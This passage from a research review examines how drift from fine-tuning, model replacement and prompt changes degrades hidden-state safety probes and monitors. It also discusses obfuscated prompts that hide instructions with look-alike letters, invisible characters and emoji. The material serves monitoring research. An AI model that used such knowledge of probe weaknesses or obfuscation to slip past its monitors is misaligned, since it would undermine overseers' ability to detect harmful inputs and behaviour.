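Shire and Kim also measured the direction of some real shifts. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. After 100 training steps, they calculated how far the average hidden state for harmless prompts had moved. They first divided each coordinate by its standard deviation across prompts, so the lengths below are in standard deviations.

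| Training data | Length of shift | Cosine with the probe's weights | Movement along the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 17.5 | −0.0014 | −0.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 22.3 | 0.0352 | 0.78 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The safety shift was only 27% longer than the general shift but moved the hidden states about 30 times as far along the probe's weights. Even the safety shift was almost perpendicular to the weights, at about 88 degrees. Averaged over the model's layers, the false-positive rate was off its target by a factor of about 4.6 after safety training and 1.4 after general training. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moved harmless prompts towards the side of the probe that indicates harm, but they don't claim to have shown this. Each result comes from a single training run.

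These lengths allow a rough comparison with the simulated noise. Spread over 4,096 coordinates, a shift of 17.5 to 22.3 moves a typical coordinate by about 0.27 to 0.35 standard deviations. The longest shift in these experiments, after training on another safety dataset, moves it by about 0.9. In the toxicity study, the hidden states had length 1 and 896 coordinates, so the standard deviation of a coordinate is at most about 1/√896 ≈ 0.033 on average. Noise of 0.02 is thus at least 0.6 standard deviations, and more if the hidden states cluster together. The simulated drift was therefore not much larger than some real drift. The main difference is that Gaussian drift moves every text independently, while the lengths measured by Shire and Kim describe movement shared by all the prompts.

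### Replacing the model altogether

When a developer replaces a model with an unrelated one, the old and new vectors aren't directly comparable. Search engines have the same problem when they replace the model that turns documents into vectors. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) learns a map from the new model's vectors to the old ones, using a sample of documents that both models have processed, so that new queries still work with the old database. According to *When the Bill Falls* (2026), searches with such a map found 95% to 99% as many relevant documents as searches after reprocessing the whole database.

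Probes can be transferred between unrelated models in a similar way, though less reliably. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) maps between models using only unlabelled text, and reports that maps that fit the hidden states more closely don't necessarily transfer the probe better. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) uses probes that keep at least 85% of their above-chance AUC on average when moved to another model. These probes were also more robust than ordinary probes to updates of the original model, but they sometimes failed even when the new model represented the relevant property clearly.

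### Obfuscated prompts

Text can also shift hidden states without any change to the model. In *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks* (May 2026), Mashaido and Das studied prompts that hide instructions among look-alike letters, invisible characters and emoji. They used templates to generate 10,000 sentences for each of four classes: clean sentences, sentences with an instruction before them, sentences with an instruction after them, and obfuscated sentences. They trained three small models from the BERT family to tell the classes apart, and all three were about 99% accurate.

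Mashaido and Das give distances only for DistilBERT. On average, two clean prompts were 1.71 apart, and a clean and an obfuscated prompt were 24.34 apart. But the closest clean and obfuscated prompts were only 1.02 apart, an overlap that Mashaido and Das call "latent embedding collapse." They argue that high accuracy conceals a fragile representation.

The minimum is weak evidence for this, because a single pair among millions can determine it. The distances between clean and obfuscated prompts have a standard deviation of 4.51. If about 4% of the obfuscated prompts lay among the clean ones and the rest were about 25 away, the average and standard deviation would be almost exactly as reported. DistilBERT misclassified 0.7% of all prompts, which would be 2.8% of the obfuscated class if all the errors fell there, so many of the overlapping prompts may be ones it got wrong. Some of the overlapping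 prompts may also have changed very little, since the obfuscation was random.

The study doesn't measure how far obfuscation moves a given prompt, because it compares whole classes instead of comparing each prompt with its altered version. Training had also pushed the classes apart, so the distance of 24 is weak evidence about an ordinary language model.

### Ordinary changes to a prompt

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, compared prompts with altered versions of the same prompts. They tested the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B on classification tasks, such as choosing the right ending for a story. Format changes altered labels and punctuation, such as changing "Sentence 1:" to "Sentence 1):". Text changes added typos, invisible characters or markup. For each task, the researchers made 200 altered versions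 of each of 200 examples.

| | Llama | Olmo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost to format changes (%) | 26.2 | 16.7 | 17.9 |
| Accuracy lost to text changes (%) | 21.3 | 26.9 | 2.8 |
| Share of format loss recovered (%) | 20.1 | 67.8 | 93.4 |
| Share of text loss recovered (%) | 66.4 | 51.1 | 55.2 |

The losses are large for changes that a person would barely notice, but the researchers had selected tasks on which the changes did harm. On the six tasks they selected for Llama, format changes lowered accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points. Across all 24 tasks they list for that model, the average loss was about 6 points, and accuracy rose on eight of them.

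The lower half of the table comes from correcting for what Zhou and colleagues call perturbation-induced bias. If M(x) is one of the model's internal features for a prompt x, and M(x + δ) is the same feature after a random change δ, the bias is the average of M(x + δ) − M(x) over many changes. The bias would be zero if the changes scattered the feature evenly around its original value. On one task with Llama, it was nonzero for a large proportion of the 4,096 features just before the output.

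Their theory shows why this matters. Let C be the largest bias for any of m prompts and V the largest variance. With probability at least 1 − φ, the feature then changes by less than

C + √(Vm/φ)

on every prompt. Making the model less sensitive to individual changes reduces V, but C remains. The correction estimates the bias from the prompt's own features and subtracts it from the model's output scores. It recovered at least half of the lost accuracy in five of the six combinations of model and type of change, though accuracy on unaltered prompts fell by 1% to 16% on average. The 20% for Llama is so low mainly because of one task where there was little to recover and the correction made things much worse.

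In a smaller experiment, text changes lowered Qwen's score on GSM-8K, a set of school maths problems, by 34.3 points. Zhou and colleagues then corrected the model's hidden states along a single direction. This recovered 69% of the loss at layer 8 but lowered the score further at layer 32.

Real changes to text seem to move hidden states along a few shared directions, like the successful jailbreaks that Yu and colleagues studied. Zhou and colleagues found that the features for each task varied mainly along four or five directions. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all directions, so with 896 coordinates, only about 0.6% of its squared length would fall within any given five. Zhou and colleagues do not report the shifts as a fraction of the features' length, so it is unclear how a typing error compares in size with the simulated drift.
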